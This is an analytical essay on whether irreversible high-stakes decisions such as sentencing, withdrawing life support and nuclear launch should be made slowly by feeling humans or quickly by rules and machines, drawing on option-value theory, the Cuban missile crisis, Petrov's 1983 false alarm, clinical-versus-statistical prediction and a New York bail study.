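# Deliberation, delay and emotion in high-stakes human decisions

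## What an irreversible decision is, and when waiting pays

An irreversible decision is one whose effects no one can undo, or can undo only with a loss nearly as great as the harm itself. Doctors who end life support, judges who pass sentence and officers who order a missile launch all make such decisions. People usually make them slowly and with strong feelings about what may follow, while automated systems can make the same kinds of choices in seconds by following rules. Some people think slowness and feeling protect against grave mistakes. Others think both mostly add error, and still others would let machines decide the clear cases and pass the rest to people. Much of this dispute depends on what delay is good for, and economists and philosophers had answered much of that question well before it arose about machines.

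*High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) defines a high-stakes decision as one that may bring a large financial or emotional loss and is costly to reverse. Its example is a householder on a river bank deciding whether to buy flood insurance. Uncertainty is separate from irreversibility. A surgeon who amputates a gangrenous leg cannot undo the operation but may have little doubt about what would happen without it, whereas an investor who buys shares may be very unsure of them but can sell them tomorrow.

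The hard cases combine high stakes, irreversibility and uncertainty, though not in the same way. When doctors withdraw a ventilator from a patient who cannot breathe without it, the patient dies, and they cannot reverse the decision if their prognosis was wrong. They can often wait some days and reassess, but the patient may suffer during that time. Criminal sentences differ in how much of the harm a court can undo. An execution is final, while a court that discovers it has jailed an innocent person can free and compensate him but cannot give back the years. A commander who orders a missile launch on a warning of attack cannot recall the missile, may have only minutes to decide, and does not know whether the warning is real. If it is real, holding fire may also cause irreparable losses.

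### The option value of waiting

The economic theory of waiting began with studies of land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a planner who must choose between developing a natural area and preserving it, and who will know more about the benefits later. Development is irreversible, so preserving the area now lets the planner choose the better use later, with more information. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain future benefit with an average, which leaves out the value of being able to choose later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest, and showed that planners who work with averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

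Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later put the point in one expression. Let θ stand for what the planner does not yet know, B(1, θ) for the future benefit of developing the land, and B(0, θ) for that of leaving it alone. The value of learning θ before choosing is then

E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

where E means the expected value, the average over the possible states of the world, each weighted by its probability. The first term is the average result of making the best choice in each state. The second is the result of making the single choice that is best on average. The difference can be zero but never negative.

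Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a similar result for business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm can sink money into a factory today, or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. If it builds today, it gives up the chance to decide later, and Dixit and Pindyck count that lost chance as part of the cost of building.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose acting brings a gain of 100 with probability 0.8 and a loss of 300 with probability 0.2, while not acting brings neither. Waiting costs 10 and reveals whether acting would bring the gain or the loss.

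- Act now: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20
- Wait, then act only if acting brings the gain: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 10 = 70
- Act now, where a wrong act can be undone for a total loss of 30: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74

Waiting can be the better choice when an act is final, even if acting now is a good bet. In this example, waiting is worth 70 whether or not a wrong act can be undone. That is 50 more than acting now is worth if the act is final, but less than acting now is worth if a mistake can be undone. The probabilities and the loss from delay are the same in both cases, and only the loss from a mistake differs. Acting now becomes the better choice once that loss falls below 50. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the same rule for irreversible investment, which is to commit only when the loss from deferring exceeds the value of the information gained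 by waiting.

Fisher argues that the environmental economists' value of information and Dixit and Pindyck's value of postponement are formally the same. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, follows Christian Traeger's 2014 proof that they are related but distinct. In the example, the information is worth 60, the difference between 80 and 20, but the option to wait is worth only 50, because the decider pays 10 to use it. Fisher's derivation cancels the first-period terms, which is valid only if someone who expected to learn nothing would also have waited. The difference is harmless for most purposes, but it matters when waiting means losing a lot, as it does for a commander with minutes to spare.

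In practice, waiting seldom reveals the whole truth. Suppose the delay provides only a test that is right nine times in ten, whether the truth is favourable or unfavourable. A decider who acts only on a favourable result can expect 66, or 56 after subtracting 10 for the delay, which is still far better than the 20 expected from acting at once. If the test is right only six times in ten, the expected value after the delay is 14, so acting at once is better. The break-even accuracy is about 64 per cent. The case for waiting therefore depends on what the delay is likely to reveal and how reliably, not only on whether the act is irreversible and dangerous.

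Economists have produced few estimates of option values outside such examples, so it is hard to say how large they are. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world, justified a larger increase. In a survey of only 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, respondents wanted a discount for committing at once instead of a year later, when they would be better informed. That discount was more than 75 per cent of what they would pay on average.

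### When free information helps

Philosophers reached the same idea by asking why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide than one based on less, if each is correct given its evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that, for an ideal agent, free information never lowers expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the idea through Leonard Savage's 1954 book to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

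The proof takes few steps. An agent must choose one act j from a list, and could first make an observation with several possible results k. Let f(j, k) be the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the observation gives result k. An agent who looks first can choose the best act for each result; an agent who does not look must choose one act for all of them. The two expected utilities are the two sides of

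Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent who looks first can still choose the same act whatever the result. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best under every result, in which case the observation could not have changed the decision. In the example above, a free and perfect observation raises the expected value from 20 to 80.

Practical decisions break Good's strict conditions in several ways. Delay nearly always does some harm, and the harm may grow steeply. A patient on a ventilator runs a growing risk of infection, and a defendant held in custody until sentencing loses days that an acquittal on appeal will not restore.

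Inaction can itself be irreversible. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered if the danger proves small, but warming that occurs while governments wait for better science can't be reversed either. If the opportunity to act might disappear during the delay, waiting remains the better choice in the numerical example until the chance of that happening reaches 62.5 per cent. If missing the opportunity also brings a loss of 200, the threshold drops to about 18 per cent. People are poor at recognising the risks of waiting. Kunreuther and colleagues report that people who face hard trade-offs often keep to the status quo or avoid the choice, as though not deciding were no decision. But a doctor who puts off a conversation about life support for another week is also deciding to continue treatment for that week.

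Finally, Good assumes that whoever decides later will revise probabilities correctly from new evidence and choose by the same values as before. Kunreuther and colleagues describe an earthquake simulation in which participants revised their beliefs in nearly the opposite way. When protective building did not work, they took the continuing damage as a sign that they had spent too little, and when it did work, they took the lack of damage as a sign that earthquakes were mild. People who misread feedback this way make worse decisions as they get more of it.

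People's values can also change while they wait. After three weeks at a bedside, a family may want something different from what it wanted on the first night. The later view is sometimes wiser, but this doesn't follow from Good's theorem, which uses the same fixed set of values on both sides of its inequality.

Information can also change the options themselves. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first find out who the villain is. Knowing would spoil the novel, so the reader does better to choose uninformed. Someone who replies that reading a spoiled novel is a different act can keep the theorem, but must admit that the observation was not free. A patient deciding whether to hear a grim prognosis is in much the same position, because knowing it changes what their remaining months are like.

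### What people do with a delay

Arrow, Fisher and Good all treat waiting as a way to get information. A delay can also provide two other things, which need separate evidence.

A delay can give people time to think more about facts they already have. A judge who rereads the file overnight may notice that two statements conflict, even though the file contains nothing new about the defendant. An ideal agent would gain nothing from rereading, because it would have seen every implication at once. Good suggested something similar, that consulting one's own stock of evidence is itself a kind of observation, worth making as long as it takes almost no time or effort. For people it takes both, and whether the benefit is worth it is an empirical question (the evidence on time pressure comes later).

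A delay can also bring new information, such as a second brain scan, a new witness, or the discovery that a radar track was a flock of birds. Option value applies directly in these cases. Or it can let a feeling fade, which can help even if no one learns or works out anything in the meantime. The National Academies' *Don't Run from Emotions* (2026), part of a guide to decision-making, advises groups to stop a heated meeting, without a decision if necessary, and return to the matter after cooling off.

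A weekend adjournment may do all three, which makes it hard to tell afterwards what, if anything, improved the decision. It also matters who controls the timing. Deciders choose how much of the time allowed to use (the time taken), so a panel given a month may settle the matter in ten minutes. A waiting period is a delay that a rule imposes between asking for something and being able to act on it. It guarantees that time passes but doesn't require anyone to spend that time thinking or finding things out.

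### Three kinds of emotion

Whether a feeling should fade depends on its cause. Psychologists call an emotion integral if the decision causes it, as with a judge's dread of sending the wrong man to prison. An incidental emotion has another cause and carries over into the decision, as with the judge's lingering anger from a quarrel at breakfast. The National Academies' guide gives the example of a transportation commissioner who votes against recommended actions more often when hungry, tired or angry.

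The guide, however, distinguishes integral from incidental emotions by relevance rather than by cause. Its example of an integral emotion is the grief of a transport official who supports a helmet law because a loved one died in a motorcycle crash. That grief is clearly relevant to helmets, but it existed before the bill, so it is incidental by cause. The two tests agree in most cases. Where they disagree, the causal test is easier to apply because nobody has to decide first which feelings deserve consideration. "Integral" is used here in the causal sense.

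Anticipated emotion differs from both because the decider predicts it but does not feel it yet. A commander, for example, expects that he would never forgive himself for a mistaken launch, and weighs that as one more consequence. He may be calm as he does so, and he may be wrong about how he would feel. Delay affects the three differently. Anger from breakfast will probably pass by the afternoon whatever happens in court, while dread of the sentence may last or even grow until the sentence is passed.

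### Automated systems and deferral

An automated system here means anything that turns facts about a case into a decision or recommendation without a person choosing at that moment. A simple example is a fixed rule, such as a program that rejects every application from someone below a certain income. A statistical model estimates a probability, such as the chance that a prisoner will offend again, and a rule then converts that number into advice. A language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce text, can process a case described in ordinary words. A language model agent is a language model with tools that let it search records, send messages or run programs over many steps with little supervision.

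Deferral means that such a system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. Escalation is deferral to someone with more authority, knowledge or time than the usual reviewer. The designer sets a deferral threshold, an estimated chance of error above which the system hands the case over. The threshold sorts cases properly only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that it is right in about 90 per cent of the cases to which it assigns 90 per cent confidence. The handover helps only if the person avoids automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

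When a machine defers a decision to a person, it also delays the decision, so the same calculation about whether to wait applies. If the person can order a further test or question a witness, the handover has what economists call option value. A reviewer who gets the same file, cannot add to it and has two minutes to read it can improve on the machine only by judging that file better.

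## The case for slow decisions made by people who feel their weight

People who want irreversible decisions to be made slowly and by humans usually make two claims. The first is that someone who takes time and feels the weight of a decision will choose better than a machine or a person who is hurried or indifferent. The second is that the prisoner, the patient or the person targeted by a weapon has a right to have such a person decide, whatever the result. Evidence about mistakes bears only on the first claim. If a program sentenced defendants with half as many errors as judges make, the first claim would be false for sentencing, but defendants might still have a right to a judge.

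### Judgment, feeling and consideration

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made an early case for human decision-makers in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Ten years earlier, he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist's conversation, and it troubled him that users thought it intelligent. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, his main distinction is between deciding, a computation that someone could eventually program, and choosing, which comes from judgment and can take account of things that can't be expressed in numbers, including emotions.

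Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and may sometimes reach correct ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, traces part of this thinking to Hannah Arendt, who wrote that American policymakers in the Vietnam War "did not judge; they calculated". Weizenbaum also argued in 1972 that if no person is responsible for what a machine prints, nobody has any basis for challenging it.

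The philosopher James Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A foreign doctor may treat patients better than anyone in the village she visits, and a computer may know how to treat an infection without ever having had one. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) gives the example of MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules that recommended antibiotics and could explain its reasons. In a preliminary test, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. Where a decision can't be marked right or wrong, as with many criminal sentences, Moor would examine the machine's reasons, much as we might check a professor's reasons for a grade.

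Moor is right that Weizenbaum never shows why a machine's grounds must always be unacceptable. But Moor shares the worry about responsibility, because a computer can cause harm and cannot answer for it. He also says computers should never decide people's basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. He expects this exception to cover very little, but it may cover a good deal, since a judge who weighs mercy against deterrence, or a family that weighs another month of life against pain, is arguably setting priorities among values and not just applying them.

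Weizenbaum counted emotion as part of judgment, and the psychologist Paul Slovic has a theory of what it contributes. Slovic (2023), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, an article that first appeared in 2007, puts it in five words: "Without affect, information lacks meaning". Affect is the sense, which may be unconscious, that something is good or bad, and Slovic argues that people do not use information in a decision unless it arouses some. (The neurologist Antonio Damasio has a related hypothesis about bodily signals, which a later section examines.)

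Slovic's main example is the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Two days into the killing, the US Defense Intelligence Agency had satellite photographs of massacre sites. The United Nations commander in Rwanda thought that 5,500 more troops, if they came promptly, could save tens of thousands of people. The Security Council instead cut his force from 2,500 to 270, and 800,000 people died. In Slovic's view, governments knew about the deaths but the numbers did not move them. Similarly, a commander who can correctly recite the expected casualties of a launch but feels nothing about them may not grasp what his order will do.

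This is a good argument for feeling, but it also exposes a weakness. Slovic reports that people feel more for one victim than for many (later sections cover the experiments). He quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but could not multiply that man's suffering by a hundred million. A commander's feelings are therefore least adequate when the most lives depend on him. Slovic concludes that people need laws and institutions as well as moral feelings. Rwanda is also an awkward example for anyone who favours slowness, because the killing continued for more than two months after the United Nations secretary-general asked for a larger force.

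Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, makes the strongest claim about people's rights in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), arguing that no machine should start using lethal force unless a human has considered that particular use. He separates the empirical question of whether a machine could perform acceptably from the moral question of whether it should make such decisions at all. He argues that even a machine that was "measurably better than human performance" should only advise human decision-makers.

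Asaro's argument starts from the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection, and Red Cross guidance gives three tests for this: whether the act is likely to do enough harm, whether it would do so directly, and whether the person meant to help one side against the other. Applying these tests requires understanding people's intentions and circumstances. Weighing lives against a military objective is harder still, because there is no fixed scale of values and the person judging partly sets one. He concludes that a killing is arbitrary if no person has considered it, no matter how accurate the machine that carries it out.

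Asaro says the person deciding must have "sufficient time to be deliberative", along with training, information and responsibility for the result. Someone who approves a stream of targets by pressing a button may be no better than an automaton. Without enough time, the person hasn't really made the decision, whether or not more time would make it more accurate. Asaro wants compassion to guide the decision, but he lists extreme emotional stress among the things that make a human decision worthless.

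Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, legal scholars who oppose a ban, reply that this kind of objection ultimately rests on a moral principle that one either accepts or doesn't. Asaro answers that the principle is already implicit in the law. That isn't enough to support his argument, because the people who wrote the laws of war never had to consider deciders who weren't human.

Asaro's position could also lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose a machine acting alone would mistake a civilian for a fighter in 1 case in 100, while soldiers advised by the same machine would do so in 2, because they sometimes overrule it wrongly. Asaro would still have the soldiers decide, and one more civilian in every hundred would die. He expects that soldiers could use the machine's advice to choose better, but whether people do so is an empirical question.

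### The Cuban missile crisis

The best-known evidence that delay improves decisions comes from October 1962, and it is unusually good because President John F. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings. On 16 October he learned that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. The tapes of that day show that he and most of his advisers favoured an air strike and argued mainly about how much to bomb besides the missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that any strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire, which made waiting look risky. By evening, though, he was also describing a blockade.

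Late on 18 October, Kennedy dictated a private note recording that opinion had moved that day from a strike to a blockade. Argument seems to explain the change better than the new intelligence does. Photographs had revealed sites for longer-range missiles, which drew the Joint Chiefs of Staff towards an invasion. But George Ball, the under secretary of state, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, pressed the same point. The advisers also considered how Moscow might respond, perhaps in Berlin. A blockade also kept Kennedy's options open, because he could still order a strike later but could not undo one.

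The most useful military information came on 21 October, after Kennedy had largely settled on the blockade. According to McNamara's notes, General Maxwell Taylor told the president that the air force could destroy at most 90 per cent of the known missiles.

On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed days before to answer such an attack by bombing the site responsible, but Kennedy held back. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return he received a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a secret assurance about American missiles in Turkey. This is perhaps the moment in the crisis that best supports the case for human judgment, because Kennedy had time to think and chose not to follow a plan for attack agreed in advance.

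President Kennedy said in a television interview that December that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act within the first day. But Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had argued for the air strike, wrote in *Esquire* in 1969 that Robert Kennedy's position was based more on emotion than analysis, and credited the outcome to "plain dumb luck".

Acheson had a point about luck. Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear warheads, which American officials learned about only decades later. An invasion could have set off a nuclear war, so Kennedy was right to avoid one partly for a reason he did not know. But the blockade was dangerous too. On 27 October American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the chance of war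 at between one in three and even. If that estimate was right, the same policy could easily have led to war, and few people would then praise it as careful deliberation. The crisis is good evidence that delay changed the decision, but much weaker evidence that delay reliably leads to good decisions.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Unlike Kennedy, who had days to decide, Stanislav Petrov had minutes. On the night of 26 September 1983, Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability grade. Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it to his superiors, and he told them it was false. Some popular accounts wrongly say that he refused to press a launch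 button.

The story comes largely from interviews Petrov gave years later. He told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he reached his decision about five minutes after the alarm began. In 2013 he told the BBC that no rule limited how long an officer could think, although everyone knew that each second of delay took time from the country's leaders.

Petrov gave Hoffman several reasons. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, though this meant little at first because radar could not detect the missiles until they rose above the horizon. He also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut" and said he was only about half sure. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

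If he really was only half sure, he was probably weighing the consequences as well as the odds. Waiting for radar to reveal a real attack would have used up some minutes of scarce warning time, but a launch in response to a false report could not have been undone.

A machine could have drawn his inference about the five missiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, that the satellites raise a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000, and that false alarms always show only a few missiles. Before anyone counts the missiles, an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If only 1 real attack in 100 would start with so few, seeing five lowers that chance to about 1 in 10,000.

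Those who favour human deciders can reply that nobody had put this reasoning into the system. Its designers had not foreseen the trick of the light, and Petrov told the BBC that his instructions were to go by the computer's readings. He relied instead on what he knew about how wars start and about his own side's technology. This is a strong reply, and it does not assume that feelings are mysterious. People know a great deal that nobody selected for the task, and some of it may come to mind as a gut feeling.

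However, that knowledge does not make people reliable. Petrov told the BBC that he had a civilian education, while his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. He believed that another officer would have raised the alarm. If he was right, much depended on who was on duty. His case also does not support slow decisions, since he decided within minutes.

People remember both cases because they ended well. The comparison should also include cases in which someone wrongly dismissed a warning. On the morning of 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler reasoned that these were American bombers due from California and told the operators not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to Pearl Harbor. Like Petrov, Tyler set aside what the equipment showed because of something he knew about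 the wider situation.

### A right to a human decision

Many governments endorse some version of a right to a human decider, though none of these cases can show whether people have such a right. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among its supporters. Under their proposals, a person with final authority would review important automated decisions, such as housing loan decisions and court rulings. Many of these commitments appear in ethics guidelines, but European data protection law gives people a legal right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, as The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* points out. For an irreversible decision, such as an execution, the right is useful only if the review comes before anyone acts.

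The legal scholar Aziz Huq published the most thorough objection in 2020. He considered four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and found none of them sufficient. The first was accuracy, but people are not always more accurate than machines. The second was the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, which an automated process can sometimes serve and a human official can ignore. The other two were the complaint that machines do not reason about people as individuals and the possible harm to people outside the case. Huq instead proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which he meant to include due process, privacy and equal treatment. Calibration in the narrow sense would not be enough, because a program that gave every prisoner the average chance of reoffending would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell one prisoner from another.

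In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist more on a human decision-maker as the stakes rise, despite evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. If machines make fewer mistakes in those fields, the right to a human decision does the most harm where mistakes are most damaging.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply to arguments like this, which start from the flaws in human decisions. They argue that such arguments leave out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. Asaro gives a more specific reason based on due process, which he understands as the right to question a rule, and its application to one's own case, before someone capable of understanding the objection. A defendant might say that the people who wrote a sentencing rule never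 foresaw circumstances like hers. Evidence that a sentencing program is usually right about similar defendants would not answer her objection. Huq could let her appeal to a person with the power to set the rule aside, but he would then be granting much of what Asaro wants, at least in cases like hers.

A right of this kind still has to be worth the added risk of error to the people who hold it. Suppose a judge listens carefully to an innocent defendant but convicts him, when a machine would have acquitted him. The defendant would surely have preferred the acquittal to the hearing. Asaro says that no level of machine performance would justify replacing the human decider. A defendant choosing before the trial might accept a slightly higher risk of a wrongful conviction to have a judge hear him, but probably not a much higher one.

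## The case for fast decisions made by rule

The extra risk the defendant would accept depends on how often judges are wrong and how often a rule would be. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s, and people who favor giving more decisions to machines usually start from those results. These advocates also argue that machines lack the feelings that lead people to do harm, and that a threat is more convincing when nobody can call it off.

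### Experts, formulas and noise

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician who thinks over a patient's history and test results predicts better than a formula that combines the same facts. In nearly all of the about twenty studies he found, the formula did as well or better. Such a formula may simply add up points. It can also include human impressions, such as an interviewer's rating of how anxious a patient seems, because Meehl was comparing ways to combine facts, regardless of who collected them.

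*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a review published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the later studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, though they were substantially better in only 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. But few studies favoured the experts. Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5 per cent of 136 studies favoured the clinician. Where the two are equally accurate, the formula is usually cheaper and faster, but giving people a right to a human decision would not reduce accuracy.

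One reason formulas do well is that they give the same answer whenever they get the same facts. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made this the subject of their 2021 book *Noise*. They use "noise" for unwanted variation between judgments that ought to agree, and "bias" for errors that lean in one direction. The two add up in a simple way:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose two defendants each deserve five years, and one judge gives three while another gives seven. The average sentence is right, so the bias is zero, but both sentences are wrong. *Noise* describes a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders. The judges unanimously chose prison in only 3 cases. In one fraud case the average term was 8.5 years and the longest was life. Judges may vary more when they read a short description than when they hear a whole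 trial, but differences like these would have to be much smaller to be acceptable.

A rule can still be consistently wrong. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a fixed bail schedule for minor offences that tied release to the ability to pay and kept many poor defendants in jail. Two people on the same charge faced the same sum, so the schedule had little noise of this kind, but it had a large bias. Defenders of rules answer that anyone can read a schedule, see what is wrong with it and correct it for everybody at once, whereas nobody can detect noise by looking at one defendant's sentence. That is a good answer if someone notices the fault in time, but if the rule decides executions, a correction comes too late for people already wrongly put to death.

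Meehl himself pointed out that a formula may correctly give a man a high chance of going to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. However, Meehl doubted that clinicians often have evidence as clear as a broken leg. If they set the formula aside on weaker grounds, they bring back the errors it was meant to remove. Much therefore depends on whether people can recognise the real exceptions, especially when nobody can correct a missed one afterwards.

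### Bail decisions in New York

Bail is a good test of these claims because judges make many bail decisions and the courts soon learn what released defendants went on to do. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges should consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to return to court. As with a prison sentence, a court can undo only part of the harm from a mistake. The average jail stay in New York City is about two months, and a stay that long can damage a person's work and family life.

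In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a program to predict what defendants would do if released. According to their 2017 working paper, the data covered 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The program used facts available to the judge, such as the current charge and previous record, but not race. The researchers tested it on cases not used in training.

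Judges released 73.6 per cent of defendants. If the program had released the same share, starting with those at lowest risk, 24.7 per cent fewer would have missed court. Or the city could have jailed 41.9 per cent fewer people with no change in the number who missed court. Kleinberg and colleagues call missed appearances "crime" for convenience, so the fall in crime that people quote from this study is mainly a fall in missed court dates. The judges did worst with high-risk defendants. They released 48.5 per cent of those the program ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

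One objection is that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may jail a young man because he has a gang tattoo that the data do not record. The program would treat him like the young men without tattoos whom judges released, and might wrongly release him. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) treats these missing outcomes as a general problem for programs that learn from past bail cases, because filling the gaps takes expert knowledge as well as statistics.

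Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided having to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, who got similar cases more or less by chance. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants. The next fifth jailed another 6.6 per cent of defendants, and missed appearances fell by 9.9 per cent. If the program had instead chosen the riskiest of the people released by the most lenient judges, it could have achieved the same fall by jailing only another 2.8 per cent. This comparison needs no guess because the lenient judges had released everyone in it, and the courts recorded whether those people appeared.

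If the program made every decision, it would release some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to guess whether those people would have missed court. As a worst case, they assumed that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court. Even then, the program would cut missed appearances by about 14 per cent (58 per cent of its advantage without that assumption), or the number of people in jail by about 19 per cent (44 per cent of its advantage).

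Judges may also have aims other than preventing missed court dates. They may care more about violence, whatever the law tells them. Yet a program trained only on missed appearances would also have reduced arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3 per cent. Its gains did not depend on jailing more black and Hispanic defendants, because they were almost as large when the researchers held those numbers at the judges' level. Mercy towards someone with a job or a family is harder to test, but *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that the gains remained after accounting for employment and marital status.

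The same review describes a 2024 reanalysis by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who used the same data but assumed less about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions where they made these mistakes improved the results, but whether replacing all their decisions was better depended on the weight given to each aim. This seems the fairest reading of the bail evidence, and it supports using the program for fewer decisions than the headline figures suggest.

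The study's best evidence about noise comes from a second program, which Kleinberg and colleagues trained to predict the judges' decisions, without data on how defendants later behaved. Releasing people in the order it predicted still worked better than the judges' actual decisions. The program copied the judges' usual practice but not their departures from it, so whatever prompted those departures must have made the decisions worse on average, though some judges no doubt had good reasons in particular cases.

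Other programs have done less well. *Man and machine* describes a study of the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool for American courts, in which the tool's recommendations were harsher than judges' own decisions and more often wrong. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which 400 people recruited online read short accounts of real defendants and predicted who would offend again. They were right 62 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. They may have done so well partly because they learned after each prediction whether it was correct. Judges do not get this feedback, and people in similar experiments without it did considerably worse.

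The New York gains also come from a simulation that assumes every judge follows the program, whereas real judges often overrule such tools. A bigger limit for irreversible decisions is the shortage of cases. Kleinberg and colleagues had data on hundreds of thousands of defendants, but nobody has a record of nuclear attacks and the launch decisions that followed. Their results also don't depend on speed. A court could run the program, wait a week and run it again, and the decision would be just as consistent.

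### Decisions without empathy, fear or anger

Some critics of human judgment think feeling would mislead people even if it affected everyone in the same way. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom uses "empathy" to mean feeling what another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight because it picks out one person and leaves others in the dark, and because we point it most readily at people who are close to us or like us.

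Bloom gives the example of Willie Horton, a convicted murderer who failed to return from a weekend's leave from a Massachusetts prison and in 1987 raped a woman and attacked her fiancé. The case turned much of the public against such leave. Bloom points out that the programme may still have prevented more crimes than it caused, but nobody can feel empathy for the victim of a crime that did not happen. Similarly, bail judges may read about someone hurt by a defendant they released, but they never find out which of the defendants they jailed would have been harmless.

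Bloom recommends compassion, meaning concern for others without sharing their pain, together with careful reasoning about consequences. A program that ranks defendants by risk lacks compassion as well as empathy, so it avoids empathy's biases, but someone must still decide how much a month in jail matters compared with a missed court date. His argument therefore supports having people write rules in advance, with no single victim in front of them, more than it supports leaving value judgments to a machine.

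The psychologist Daryl Cameron and others reply that the limits of empathy are partly a choice, because people hold back their feelings when caring seems too demanding, and could learn to extend them. Even if that is right, a judge with forty cases to hear today doesn't have time to learn this first. Slovic's objection is more fundamental, because he thinks people who feel nothing about a number may not use it at all. But his theory is about how people decide, and a program applies whatever weight its designers gave to each death.

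In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they would not act from fear, anger or a wish for revenge. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software in the robot that would check each proposed attack and block any that broke the laws of war.

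Arkin's best point is about self-preservation. A frightened soldier who sees a man reaching into his coat may shoot at once, because he could be killed if he waits. An army can buy another robot if it loses one, so the robot can hold fire until it sees what the man takes out. In terms of the theory of waiting, using a robot reduces the harm from delay. The robot's advantage here is that it can decide later, though Arkin's argument is often taken as a case for speed.

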